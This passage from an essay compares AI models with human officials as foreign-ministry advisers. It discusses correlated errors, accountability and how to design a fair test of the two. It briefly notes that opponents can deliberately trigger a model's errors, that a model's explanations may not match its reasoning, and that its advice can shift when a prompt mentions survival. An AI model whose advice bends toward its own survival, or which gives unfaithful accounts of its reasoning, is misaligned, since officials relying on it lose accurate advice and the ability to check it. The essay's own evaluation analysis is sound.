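A shared model can produce the same error everywhere at once. If 20 embassies face the same question and each official independently has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the chance that at least half of them do is about 1 in 140,000. If all 20 use one model with the same error rate, and it gives the same answer everywhere, the chance that all of them get it wrong is 10%. The real difference is smaller, because officials attend the same courses and read the same cables, and so tend to make some of the same mistakes. A ministry can also correct a model once for everyone, while it would have to retrain 20 officials one by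 one. But someone has to notice the error first, and when all 20 answers match, there is no disagreement to reveal it. The ministry also has to test the correction on other kinds of case, since biases tend to return in new contexts.

Opponents can deliberately trigger a model's errors. The 10% error rate describes ordinary cases. If an opponent can arrange a quarter of the cases so that the model always fails, the overall rate rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 32.5%. People can be manipulated too, as the trust game showed, but a ministry can test a model against thousands of attacks before using it, which it couldn't do with an official. Opponents can also practise their attacks, so the model has this advantage only if the ministry has actually done the testing.

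A minister can ask an official why she discounted a report, and may learn something from her hesitation. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its advice. But officials also make up reasons afterwards, and the ministry can remove the report and ask the model again, which it can't do with an official who has already read it. The ministry can also make the model state a probability every time, so that someone can score the estimates later.

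Accountability is the hardest of these differences to remove, because nobody can fire a model or call it before a parliamentary committee. A ministry can name an official to answer for each decision and save the prompts and the model's responses, which make a better record than memory. But naming an official who lacks the time or authority to reject the model's advice gives the ministry someone to blame without adding a check.

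### A fair comparison

A ministry could settle much of this for its own work with about 60 cases. It would give each case to the model alone, to two officials working without the model, and to two different officials using it, so that no official sees the same case twice. Thirty officials would each get eight cases, four with the model and four without.

In a fair comparison, the model and the officials have the same information. If the model can search the internet, the officials should be able to as well. The cases should be too recent for the model to have learned the outcomes in training. The forecasts should come from the same day, since a later forecaster has seen more news. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, presents expert, public and AI forecasts of the same events, but the forecasts have different dates.

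The test should be run twice because officials usually take much longer than the model. In the first run, both get two hours, which shows which does better in the same time. The second run gives officials their usual week and the model its usual few minutes, to show what the ministry would get in practice. If the model does only slightly worse in the second run, it might still be the better choice when a decision can't wait.

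Stakes are harder to match. Officials may be bolder in an exercise than when their careers depend on the result, and a model's advice can change when the prompt mentions survival. One partial solution is to give the model live cases while officials work on them, and to seal its answers until the officials have decided. But the government sees only the result of the option it chose. If it hedges, it never finds out how the neighbour would have behaved had it relied on the agreement. Forecasts of events that don't depend on the government's choice avoid this problem.

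The score should reflect how much harm each error does as well as the number of errors. Suppose two advisers each make 10 errors in 100 cases. The first adviser's errors each do 1 unit of harm, for a total of 10. Nine of the second adviser's errors do 0.5 units each and the other does 50, for a total of 54.5. The advisers have the same error rate, but few ministers would consider them equally good.

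A test of people is most likely to miss the worst errors. If the officials working alone make no disastrous errors in their 120 files, their true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 2.5%. The ministry can run the model 50 times on each of the 60 cases, but this mostly shows how the model behaves on those cases. Some files should therefore contain traps, such as an old verdict that turned out to be wrong or a document from an interested party, and the officials and the model should face the same ones.

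The published comparisons each do part of this.

| Comparison | People | How well information and time matched | What was scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | 107 security experts | Same crisis, but models had to imitate a team | Frequency of each action |
| Solopova and colleagues | Graduate students | Same reading, but only students saw first-round results | Agreement and severity |
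| Zheng and colleagues | Participants in earlier experiments | Similar rules and feedback | Wins, points and cooperation |
| Metaculus | Ten professional forecasters | Same questions, separate research | Accuracy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters in 2024 | Forecasts from different years | Accuracy |

None of the five studies has a separate group of people using the model, and forecasters who compete as humans often use AI for research anyway. The trials with radiologists and consultants described earlier studied people with AI advice, but not in strategic decisions. The two crisis studies used the material closest to a foreign ministry's work, but they had no way to score who was right. The forecasting studies could score accuracy but didn't ask anyone to choose a policy.
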